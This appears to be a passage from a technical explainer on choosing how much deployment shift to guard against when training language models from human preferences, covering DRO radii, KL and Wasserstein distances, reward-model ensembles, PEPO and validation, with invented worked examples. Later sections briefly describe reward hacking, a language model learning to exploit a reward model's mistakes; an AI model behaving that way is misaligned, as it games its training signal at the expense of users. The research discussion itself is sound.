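# How much deployment shift a trained model should be guarded against

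## The setting that decides how much shift a model is guarded against

Deployment shift is any difference between the data developers use to train a model and what the model encounters in use. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, much of that training data is human judgment. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model to favor the kind of answer they picked. The people who use the finished model may ask for other things, or disagree with the original judges about what makes a good answer. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) name geography, demographics, language and social trends as reasons for the mismatch in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*.

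Robust training methods guard against deployment shift by looking for the model that does best on the worst data within a given distance of the training data, whereas ordinary training looks for the model that does best on average on the training data itself. Someone has to choose the distance. If it is too short, the protection fails when the users change, and if it is too long, today's users get worse answers because of a change that may never come. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call this distance a "tunable size parameter" in their survey of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. There are several competing views on how to tune it.

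### How a model learns from comparisons

The usual starting point is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer y to a request x a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and derives the chance that a person prefers one answer to another from the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. The higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and about 95% with a gap of 3.

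Nobody observes these scores, so the developer estimates them with a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the recorded comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer the person chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

A further round of training turns scores into behavior. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the language model, with parameters θ, gives answer y to request x, and π_ref for the reference model, the same model before this round. The developer looks for the θ that maximizes

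E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by KL divergence (defined below), and the KL coefficient β is the weight of that penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 7 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains the reason for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only around the kind of answers in its training data, and without the penalty, the model being trained will leave that region or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

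Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β log(π_θ / π_ref) plus a term that depends on the request alone, and that term cancels when one subtracts one answer's score from another's. What remains is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons in one step by minimizing

−E[ log σ( β log (π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log (π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ) ]

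The E in this loss is an average over the recorded comparisons. Training therefore produces a good model for the people who made those comparisons and the requests they saw, but the loss does not account for anyone else.

### What can change after training

Suppose an assistant helps pupils with algebra. Next term the same pupils may ask about chemistry. This is prompt shift, a change in what people ask for. Or they may keep asking about algebra but come to prefer hints to full solutions. This is preference shift, because they now judge the same answers differently. The mix of users may also change without anyone's preferences changing, for example if adult learners, who have always wanted full solutions, grow from a tenth of the users to half.

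In *TPO*, a robust version of DPO, Jian and Yang (2026) separate three kinds of shift mathematically. They write the data as a mixture of groups. Within each group, they split the probability of a comparison into the probabilities of the request, the two candidate answers and the verdict. Changes in the group shares, the requests and the verdicts are then three different shifts, each with its own radius.

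A fourth possibility is that the standard for an acceptable answer changes. The pupils may still rank the answers in the same order but accept fewer of them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models this with a threshold. A person rejects both answers when neither reaches it and otherwise picks the better one. On a public comparison site, absolute verdicts of this sort drifted while relative ones held steady. Comparison data alone cannot reveal such a change. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the gap between two scores, so a threshold that rises equally for all answers leaves every probability unchanged.

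Protecting a model against one of these shifts does not necessarily protect it against another. Xu and colleagues designed their method for preference shift, while *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses prompt shift, although both use the same mathematical template.

### The robust objective and its distances

The template is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Let P₀ be the training distribution, z one example from it, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on that example. DRO solves

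min over θ of [ max over all P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_{z∼P}[ℓ(z; θ)] ]

A model's worst-case loss is its loss on the distribution P, no further than ρ from the training distribution, on which it does worst. We choose the model with the smallest worst-case loss. The set of permitted distributions is the uncertainty set (often called the "ambiguity set"), and ρ is its radius.

At ρ = 0, the set contains only the training distribution, so DRO is ordinary training. At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution, and only the worst case counts, however rare it was in the data. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) describes DRO as a way to find a middle ground between these extremes, given a "judicious choice" of the set.

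The choice begins with D, the distance. Three are common.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, and it runs from 0 to 1. For a population made up of groups, it is the share of users you would have to replace to turn the old mix of groups into the new one.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, is the average log-ratio of new to old probability, with the average taken over the new distribution:

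KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(z) log (P(z) / P₀(z))

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of P and P₀ matters. It is also infinite whenever P gives some probability to something that P₀ gives none, so no KL radius, however large, covers a type of user or request that is missing from the reference distribution. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that when samples come from a continuous distribution, a KL set centered on the sample contains the true distribution with probability zero.

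Wasserstein distance avoids this. If the two distributions are piles of sand, it is the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other. The developer decides how much work it takes to move a grain from one place to another. For requests, a natural choice is how far apart two requests lie in the model's internal numerical representation, so including an unseen request that resembles a familiar one adds little to the distance. Groups of users have no such built-in distances. Jian and Yang assign a value of 1 to any move between groups, which makes Wasserstein distance equal to total variation distance.

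*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists two modeling choices: the geometry that defines a plausible shift, and the radius that controls how conservative the result is. One could add a third, where to center the set of plausible shifts. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, center theirs on the reward model's scores. Their radius limits how far the true average scores for a request may lie from the estimated ones, so a larger radius relies less on the reward model and guards more against its mistakes.

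### Two groups of users, three kinds of answer

An invented example shows what the radius does. A developer must pick one style of answer for all users. 80% of them (Group A) like brevity, and the other 20% (Group B) want detail. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1.

| Style | Group A | Group B | Average with today's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Long | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.44 |

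Ordinary training picks short answers. Now let the group shares move by up to ρ in total variation distance. Short answers fare worst when group B grows to 0.2 + ρ, and satisfaction is then

1.0 × (0.8 − ρ) + 0.2 × (0.2 + ρ) = 0.84 − 0.8ρ

Medium answers please both groups equally, so they guarantee 0.70 whatever the mix. Long answers do worst when group A grows, and for radii up to 0.2 they guarantee 0.44 − 0.7ρ. This is below 0.70 and falls as ρ grows, so long answers are never the robust choice. Short and medium answers have the same guarantee when 0.84 − 0.8ρ = 0.70, which gives ρ = 0.175. At that radius, group B is 37.5% of users in the worst mix for short answers.

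A radius below 0.175 has no effect, because the robust choice is still short answers, which the developer would have chosen without DRO. Above 0.175 the robust choice is medium answers, and a radius of 0.18 gives the same product as a radius of 0.6. A real model can vary its answers by degrees, so the change would usually be more gradual, but the trade-off is the same. If the developer guards beyond 0.175 and the users do not change, they lose 0.14 of satisfaction. This is over-conservatism, performance lost by guarding against shifts that do not happen. If group B instead grows to half the users, satisfaction with short answers falls to 0.60, and guarding gains 0.10 by comparison.

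If group B reached 80% of users, short answers would score 0.36, medium answers would still score 0.70, and long answers would score 0.86. Medium answers, the robust choice, avoid the low score of short answers but aren't the best style for the new mix of users. The radius limits how far the population may move but not in which direction, and a style that hedges against movement both ways is seldom the best one for the population that results.

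The example also shows that a shift in preferences can have the same effect on average ratings as a change in who the users are. If about 22% of group A comes to judge answers as group B does, the averages are the same as if newcomers from group B had replaced 17.5% of all users. Without group labels, a developer could not tell the two apart from pooled ratings. By contrast, a stricter standard that takes 0.1 off every score lowers all the guarantees by the same amount, so the switch stays at 0.175.

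Then there is the matter of units. Here is the same movement, from 20% to 37.5% group B, in several measures:

| Measure of the shift | Value |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.175 |
| Wasserstein distance, price 1 per move | 0.175 |
| KL divergence, new mix relative to old | 0.081 |
| KL divergence, old mix relative to new | 0.072 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.191 |

Chi-square divergence is the average, over the old distribution, of the squared relative change in probability. Mandal and colleagues multiply this by one half, which would make the last entry 0.096. The same radius allows different amounts of shift under different distances. A developer who reads that 0.175 is the critical value and uses it in a method based on KL divergence will guard against a group B share of about 46%.

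### When the setting is a penalty weight

Many methods have no visible radius. They have a penalty with a weight on it, and the weight does the same job.

The link is clearest for chi-square divergence. A formula in Kuhn and colleagues implies that no distribution within chi-square radius ρ can raise the average loss by more than √ρ times the standard deviation of the loss. With short answers, the standard deviation across today's users is 0.32. The square root of 0.191 is 0.4375, and the product is 0.14, which is the drop from 0.84 to 0.70. So for this population, guarding against a chi-square radius of 0.191 is the same as subtracting 0.4375 standard deviations from the average score. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) uses this link to replace a variance penalty that is hard to optimize with a robust objective that closely approximates it.

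For Wasserstein distance the link runs through a duality result, which Jian and Yang state as a lemma. If c(u, z) is the price of moving probability from z to u, the worst expected loss within radius ρ equals

min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_{z∼P₀}[ max over u of ( ℓ(u; θ) − γ c(u, z) ) ] }

γ sets the penalty for each unit of movement away from the data. A high γ keeps the worst case close to the data, as a small radius would. In principle, one should recompute the best γ at every training step, but that takes too much computation, so Jian and Yang fix it in advance. Xu and colleagues make similar substitutions. Their Wasserstein method uses ρ as the weight on a penalty for losses that change sharply when an example changes slightly. Their KL method replaces the radius with a temperature τ and weights each training example in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ). A lower temperature puts more weight on examples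 the model handles badly.

These substitutes are convenient, but a given penalty is equivalent to a given radius only for one particular model. In the two-group example, with loss defined as 1 minus satisfaction, a temperature τ of about 0.91 raises group B's weight to 37.5% when its loss exceeds group A's by 0.8. If training narrows that gap to 0.4, the same temperature raises group B's weight only to 28%. Fixing τ therefore fixes the penalty on shift, but the size of the shift the model is guarded against changes as it learns.

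The pessimism coefficient λ is another such weight, and it is easy to confuse with β. It applies when the developer has a measure of the reward model's uncertainty, such as the disagreement among several trained reward models. An answer's score is then the mean of the models' scores minus λ times their variance. Suppose one answer has mean 1.0 and variance 0.04, and another has mean 0.9 and variance 0.01. The first scores higher at λ = 1, by 0.96 to 0.89, but the second scores higher once λ exceeds about 3.3, and at λ = 5 it leads by 0.85 to 0.80.

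Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that this rule is also a worst case. Suppose the distribution of an answer's reward can be worse than the reward model's estimate, with a penalty of β per unit of KL divergence. The worst case is then −β log E[e^(−r/β)], which equals μ − σ²/(2β) if the estimated reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². This matches the rule when λ = 1/(2β). This β penalizes distorting the rewards, whereas the KL coefficient in ordinary training penalizes moving away from the reference model. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but say they "play distinct roles and need not coincide". When they are equal, a developer who halves β from 0.1 to 0.05 only to let the model move further from the reference model also doubles λ from 5 to 10.

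Neither coefficient directly guards against a change in users. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may agree closely about what the original judges liked. Where they agree, the variance is small, so the λ penalty subtracts little from the reward, even if the next users would hate the answer. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier findings that such ensembles share failure modes. A small β doesn't make group B any happier, and a large β only preserves whatever the reference model already did for them.

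### Where the number can come from

Rahimian and Mehrotra cover the calibration of uncertainty sets in a separate chapter from their construction. One approach bases the radius on estimation error, which is how far a sample of a given size is likely to lie from the population it came from. Another tries several values and keeps the one that performs best on held-out data. A developer with domain knowledge can restrict the set to shifts that could occur, and one with a record of past changes can forecast how much users will change before the next update. With robust satisficing, the developer sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, then makes performance degrade as slowly as possible as the distribution shifts.

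These approaches differ on how far preferences move after release and on the benefits and drawbacks of guarding against that shift. For the developer with two groups of users, the questions are whether group B is likely to pass 37.5%, and whether protection in that event is worth giving up 0.14 of everyone's satisfaction until then.

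## Setting it from the error in the training data

A developer can set the radius of the uncertainty set from the number of comparisons used in training, which is known even if the developer may have no idea whether group B will pass 37.5% of users. Formulas give the likely estimation error at that sample size, and the developer makes the set just large enough to cover it. The developer then only has to choose a confidence level, usually 95%, and doesn't have to predict what users will want next year.

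Sampling error does damage even if nothing changes after release, which strengthens the case for this approach. Training favors the answers with the highest scores, which tend to be ones the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 candidate answers each have a true reward of 2, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with variance 0.5. The highest-scoring answer will score about 3.8 on average, so a developer who picks it will expect a reward of 3.8 but get 2. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe this effect, the "optimizer's curse", in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*.

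The proposed remedy is an uncertainty set that holds every distribution that could plausibly have produced the sample. If the true distribution is in the set, the model's true average loss cannot exceed its worst-case loss over the set, which the developer knows from training. So a set that contains the true distribution with 95% confidence gives the developer, before release, a ceiling on the loss that holds with 95% confidence. A radius chosen by judgment comes with no such probability. The approach also limits over-conservatism because the set shrinks as data accumulate, and with enough data the robust model approaches the best model for the true distribution.

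### A radius from the sample size

When the data fall into a finite number of categories m, such as groups of users, the rule is short. Rahimian and Mehrotra give it for a whole family of divergences, and for KL divergence it is

ρ = q / (2n)

Here n is the sample size and q is the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of m − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. With two groups there is one degree of freedom, so q is 3.84 and the radius is about 1.92/n.

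The 3.84 comes from a normal approximation to the sampling error. Let p be group B's true share of the population and p̂ its share of the sample. The error p̂ − p is roughly normal with variance p(1 − p)/n. For small errors, the KL divergence between the two mixes is about (p̂ − p)² / (2p(1 − p)). Multiplying this divergence by 2n therefore gives roughly the square of a standard normal variable, which exceeds 1.96², or 3.84, one time in twenty.

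With group B at 20% of the sample, the rule gives these radii:

| Comparisons (n) | KL radius at 95% confidence | Largest group B share in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.080 | 37.3% |
| 100 | 0.019 | 28.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 22.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.000019 | 20.2% |

A developer with two dozen comparisons would be very close to switching from short answers to medium ones, while one with 1,000 would be far from switching.

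The formula assumes n independent draws, but comparisons in preference data are often not independent, because one person judges many pairs. If 100 people made 1,000 comparisons each, the developer has 100,000 verdicts but only 100 draws from the mix of users. For the group shares, the table's second row then applies, not the fourth.

The radius also grows with the number of categories. With 1,001 kinds of request, q is about 1,075, and 100,000 comparisons give a radius of 0.0054. Even if all of that went into changing the group shares, group B would reach only about 24%. A developer who cares more about the loss than the distribution can avoid this growth. Rahimian and Mehrotra reproduce a theorem by Duchi and colleagues in which one degree of freedom is enough to give a 95% confidence interval for the lowest loss any model could achieve, however many categories there are.

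### Covering the whole distribution, or only the right model

Text does not fall into a short list of categories, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use Wasserstein distance, which also works for continuous data. They start from an inequality that bounds the probability that a sample lies further than ρ from its population. They set that bound equal to the error rate α they will accept (0.05 for 95% confidence), and solve for ρ. For reasonably large samples the result is

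ρ = ( log(c₁/α) / (c₂n) )^(1/max(d, 2))

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on d and on how quickly extreme values become rare. (The case d = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) The exponent is the trouble. In one dimension the radius shrinks like 1/√n, but in higher dimensions it shrinks like n^(−1/d), which is far slower:

| Dimensions (d) | n^(−1/max(d, 2)) at n = 100,000 | Extra data needed to halve the radius |
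|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 4 times as much |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1,024 times as much |
| 100 | 0.89 | about 10³⁰ times as much |

Language models represent a request with hundreds or thousands of numbers. At that size, extra data hardly reduce the radius at all.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn concede that their formula makes the set larger than it needs to be in practice. The constants are loose, and the formula uses no information about the sample except its size. The ceiling on the loss may also hold even when the true distribution lies outside the set. They advise using the theory to justify the method and held-out data to choose the set's size.

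Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, get a much smaller radius by requiring the set to contain only some distribution for which the best model for the true population would also be optimal, rather than the true distribution itself. To find the radius, they calculate the smallest distance the data would have to move before that model became optimal. That distance varies from sample to sample, so they set the radius to its 95th percentile.

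Estimating an average shows why this helps. Shifting every data point by the error in the sample average makes the true average the best estimate, so the radius only has to cover that error. The error is rarely more than about two standard deviations divided by √n, however odd the distribution is in other respects. In ten dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each and 100,000 data points, the radius comes to 0.014, compared with something on the order of 0.32 to cover the whole distribution.

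They apply the idea to square-root LASSO, a kind of linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The radius fixes the penalty weight, which comes to

[π / (π − 2)] × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √n

where d is now the number of predictors and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 100,000 data points and α = 0.05, the weight is 0.024 for 10 predictors and 0.035 for 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in dimension raises it by less than half. In their experiments this weight did about as well as one from cross-validation, without the repeated training runs.

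These results cover regression and similar problems with a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. The loss for fine-tuning a language model is not convex, so a developer could use the same reasoning, but the guarantee would not apply.

### Alternatives that the data could not rule out

Economists have proposed a similar rule. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) study a decision maker who relies on a model of the economy and suspects that it is slightly wrong. The model could be wrong in endless ways, and guarding against all of them would be paralyzing. They argue that the decision maker should worry only about errors too small to show up in the historical record, because a statistician with the same record would easily have spotted a larger one.

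The detection-error probability, p, makes this precise. It measures how hard it is to distinguish the decision maker's own model, A, from the worst-case model, B, for a given degree of caution. Each model generates simulated data of the same length as the real record, and a likelihood-ratio test picks whichever model gives the data the higher probability. p is the average of two error rates, how often the test picks B when A generated the data and how often it picks A when B did. It is 0.5 when the models are identical and falls toward 0 as they become more different. The decision maker raises the degree of caution until p drops to a chosen threshold.

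The threshold for p varies between papers. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), which had 74 observations and simulated the test 2,000 times, accepts worst cases with p of 0.2 or more. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) suggests a threshold of 0.01 or 0.05, which allows more distant alternatives. It also sets one radius for the whole model, whereas Hansen and Sargent calibrate to the worst case for a particular decision.

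QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture in quantitative economics, works out a case in which no simulation is necessary. If the worst case moves the mean of a standard normal variable by w, then over n observations

p = Φ(−|w|√n / 2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the KL divergence between the two models is w²/2 per observation. Combining these gives a KL radius of 1.42/n for a threshold of 0.2 and 5.41/n for a threshold of 0.05. The chi-square rule gave 1.92/n at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.16. In this simple case, then, the two approaches are one rule with different conventions about how much doubt to tolerate, and both radii shrink in proportion to 1/n.

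### Pessimism over an ensemble of reward models

With an ensemble of reward models, the developer can estimate the error for each answer. Coste and colleagues (2024), whose work Hahami and colleagues review, tried three ways to combine the models' scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and applying the variance penalty, weighted by the pessimism coefficient λ.

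Suppose five reward models score two answers. The careful answer gets 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6. The flashy answer gets 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 2.8 and 0.2, so four models score it highly and one scores it very low.

| Rule | Careful answer | Flashy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Lowest score | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.95 | 1.64 |
| Mean − 5 × variance | 1.50 | −5.20 |

Of the rules compared here, only the mean ranks the flashy answer first. With the variance penalty, the order flips once λ passes about 0.28, so λ determines which answer the language model learns to give. Coste and colleagues left λ to be tuned.

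The worst-case argument of Hahami and colleagues, outlined earlier, offers a value for it. Let p(r) be the developer's distribution for an answer's true reward, and let an imaginary adversary replace it with a worse distribution Q at the price of β per unit of KL divergence. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The adversary does best by reweighting p in proportion to e^(−r/β), which moves probability toward low rewards. Substituting this Q back in gives −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Take the logarithm, multiply by −β, and the pessimistic score is

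μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The other two rules are the extremes of the general formula. As β grows, the penalty on distortion increases and the formula approaches the mean. As β falls toward zero, the penalty vanishes and the formula approaches the lowest score in the ensemble.

Suppose an answer has μ = 2 and σ² = 0.5. Its score is 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 at β = 1 and 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 at β = 0.1. The evidence about the answer is the same in both cases, but the developer assumes much more distortion at β = 0.1. The adversary's distribution then has a mean of −3, about seven standard deviations below the estimate, which is further than any ordinary confidence level reaches. A 95% lower bound on the reward would be 0.84, which corresponds to a λ of about 2.3, compared with 5 at β = 0.1.

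So the ensemble provides σ², but nothing in the data determines λ. Hahami and colleagues get λ = 1/(2β) by reusing the KL coefficient β, which they do only "for simplicity". Their more general version replaces β with cβ, and the developer still has to choose c according to how pessimistic they want to be.

The variance is also hard to estimate. For normally distributed scores, its relative error with K reward models is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five models. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 models, whereas Coste and colleagues used between three and ten. A smaller β magnifies the effect of this error on the score. In the example with σ² = 0.5, an error of 71% moves the score by about 0.18 at β = 1 and by about 1.8 at β = 0.1.

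The normal formula can also produce absurdly low scores. At β = 0.1, it gave the flashy answer −5.2, although the lowest score from the five models was 0.2. The general formula, applied directly to the five scores, gives 0.36. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a value below the lowest one. They still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because the general one reacts strongly to a single low score and a few models aren't enough to estimate the finer shape of the distribution.

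Even a precise variance is useful only if it tracks how wrong the reward model is likely to be. Hahami and colleagues note that training on recorded choices makes this harder, because a preference that 51% of people share and one that 99% share can produce the same label. They suspect that a hand-tuned λ has partly been compensating for this miscalibration. If so, replacing it with 1/(2β) would remove that correction.

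### Confidence bounds and pessimistic DPO

A more literal way to apply a confidence level is to calculate a confidence interval for each answer's reward and use the lower end. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do this for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a request and the reward model picks one. They pick the answer with the highest lower bound. They prove that the expected gap between this choice and the ideal one shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, and report that the method improved on ordinary best-of-N in tests with language models. The penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance, and the confidence level sets that multiple, so there is no separate λ to choose.

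The intervals depend on the statistical model behind them. Liu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as those from a language model with its last layer removed. They also assume that everyone shares the same underlying reward and that people differ only in how reliably they choose the better answer. A number that depends on a person's background measures this reliability. If it is negative, the person tends to choose the worse answer, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a lack of expertise or even hostility.

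That is a reasonable way to treat careless raters, but it handles real disagreement badly. In the two-group example, group B ranks short, medium and long answers in the opposite order from group A. This model would learn group A's taste as the true reward and treat group B's rankings as mistakes. With more data, the confidence interval would narrow around a reward that doesn't match the preferences of a fifth of users.

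DPO has no separate reward model to be pessimistic about, so the pessimism has to be applied some other way. Earlier pessimistic versions needed the distribution that produced the training answers, which developers often don't have, for example when the answers came from another company's model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that doesn't need it. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the language model on each. During training, it adds a positive amount to the score gap inside the DPO loss, so that each add-on learns a smaller gap between the chosen and rejected answers than it otherwise would. To produce an answer, it takes the lowest probability that any of the resulting models gives each candidate and rescales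 these probabilities.

For example, three members might give three answers the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The first answer has the highest average, 0.40. Leaving aside a correction that PEPO makes for each member, the lowest probabilities for each answer are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The second answer now ranks highest because every member gives it a probability of at least 0.3. In practice there are too many possible answers to list, so PEPO draws one from a single member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. In this example it would need two draws on average, and more if the members disagreed more.

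Barla and colleagues prove, for finite sets of requests and answers, that PEPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. Ordinary DPO can do far worse than such a policy unless the data cover every policy it might have learned. In their experiments, PEPO consistently beat DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it also did well at 34 billion. But they tuned both the amount added to the gap, which made little difference over the range they tried, and the number of members, which mattered more. Here too, the developer decides how much weight to give the members' disagreement, even though the data determine its size.

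### Why sampling error does not measure future change

Every guarantee so far assumes that future users come from the population that supplied the training data. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) note that a model might perform worse than expected after release because it fitted the quirks of a small sample or because the population changed. A radius meant to guard against the first problem should shrink to zero as n grows. When the population may change, they write, the radius may also depend on the decision maker's attitude to risk, and choosing it is "not purely a statistical problem". Rahimian and Mehrotra likewise warn that rules based on the sample may be unsuitable when future data come from a different distribution.

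With 100,000 comparisons, the KL radius is about 0.00002. In the two-group example, guarding only becomes worthwhile at a radius of 0.081, about four thousand times larger. KL divergence exaggerates this gap because it grows with the square of a small shift. Measured in shares of users, the ratio is about 70, since the set allows group B to grow by a quarter of a percentage point and guarding becomes worthwhile at 17.5 points. By either measure, a developer who follows the rule will ship short answers, as they would without DRO.

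The radius also depends on the amount of training data rather than on how much users will change. Suppose two companies serve the same users, but one has 1,000 comparisons and the other has 100,000. Their users will change by the same amount next year, yet the first company guards against a KL radius a hundred times larger. If a company spends two years collecting comparisons before it trains, its radius shrinks the whole time, even though its oldest data are drifting out of date. The high-dimensional Wasserstein formula errs toward a larger radius, which may well cover next year's shift, but only by accident.

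Detection-error probability has the same limit. A statistician with 100,000 comparisons can reject the claim that group B made up 37.5% of the people who supplied them, but not the claim that group B will make up 37.5% of users next year, because the data don't cover next year. Anderson and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that one unknown law governs both the past and the future, so that a large error in the model would already have shown up in the data. Many economists would accept that assumption for the economy's basic dynamics, but it is much harder to accept for a chatbot whose users arrive from new countries and professions.

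Economists have objected to the method on similar grounds. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) recounts Levin and Williams's 2003 criticism that the robustness of such rules "may be somewhat illusory", since policymakers are uncertain about much more than the immediate neighborhood of one reference model.

As mentioned earlier, the reward models in an ensemble can agree on a score that is out of date. After the algebra pupils come to prefer hints, five reward models trained on last year's verdicts might all still score a full solution at about 2, with a variance of 0.01. Even at β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.05, so the full solution still scores 1.95 and the language model keeps producing it. Splitting the data as PEPO does wouldn't help, because every subset comes from last year's pupils.

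Prompt shift is a partial exception. If the pupils start asking about chemistry, reward models trained only on algebra may score answers differently from one another, which would raise the variance and trigger the penalty. But developers shouldn't count on this. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) in which the worst-case rule could do worse than the plain mean when the ensemble was too small or its members too similar.

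A supporter of these methods can fairly reply that they were not designed to do what this criticism expects of them. Hahami and colleagues propose pessimism as a defense against reward hacking, where the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They point to experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), who used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. As training went on, the scores from the ordinary and stronger reward models diverged. This problem occurs on the day of release, with the original users and requests. Estimating the reward model's error is the right way to measure it, and PEPO's results suggest that acting on that estimate improves real models. A developer who expected no change in users would still have good reason to use a pessimism coefficient.

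To cover both sampling error and movement in the population, the radius can be the sum of an allowance for each. Total variation and Wasserstein distance both obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the training sample to next year's users is at most the sampling error plus the distance the population has moved. With comparisons from 100,000 different people, the allowance for sampling error in the group shares is about 0.0025. The allowance for movement would have to be 0.175 to cover growth in group B up to the point where medium answers become the better choice, and it is impossible to calculate from last year's comparisons whether that is too much or too little.

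## Setting it by validation

A developer who can't calculate how much shift to guard against can choose the amount by validation. They train one model for each candidate amount, score every model on data kept out of training, and keep the amount with the best score.

Validation measures how the finished model performs on examples it has never seen, which is what the developer cares about. It needs no convex loss, no constants from an inequality and no assumption about how reward errors are distributed. It also lets the developer compare settings that have different units, by comparing the models they produce. This works for a KL radius of 0.081 and a total variation radius of 0.175, which are hard to compare as numbers, and also for a temperature τ or a pessimism coefficient λ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for coping with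 unfamiliar data is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its settings.

What the developer learns depends on which data they hold out.

### Random folds

Suppose a developer has comparisons from 5,000 people and eight candidate radii. In ordinary cross-validation, they divide the people at random into five folds of 1,000. For each radius, they train on four folds and score the model on the fifth, repeat this until every fold has served as test data, and average the five scores. They then pick the radius with the best average and use it to train a final model on all the comparisons. That takes 41 training runs, so the developer of a large model may settle for a single held-out set. Researchers have published results for reward models trained with a range of values of ρ.

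All of a person's comparisons should go in the same fold, because a model tested on people it has already learned from will look better than it is. The score should be the ordinary loss, because worst-case loss rises with the radius by definition, so comparing worst-case losses would always select a radius of zero.

In the two-group example, each fold of 1,000 people contains about 20% from group B, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. A fold with 37.5%, the share at which medium answers do as well as short ones, would be about 14 standard deviations above that. Short answers therefore do best in every fold, and the developer will choose no guarding, or an amount that changes nothing, whether or not the users are about to change.

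Random splitting gives the training and test data the same distribution. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters on nine regression data sets. They used held-out data to build prediction intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time, then reweighted the test data along its main direction of variation. Even small shifts often pushed coverage below 95%, sometimes far below.

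Held-out comparisons also miss the new kinds of answers a model writes once it has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, because they contain only answers that existed before training. To tune λ or the KL coefficient β, a developer would therefore need people to judge what each candidate model writes.

### Holding out a country, a topic or the latest months

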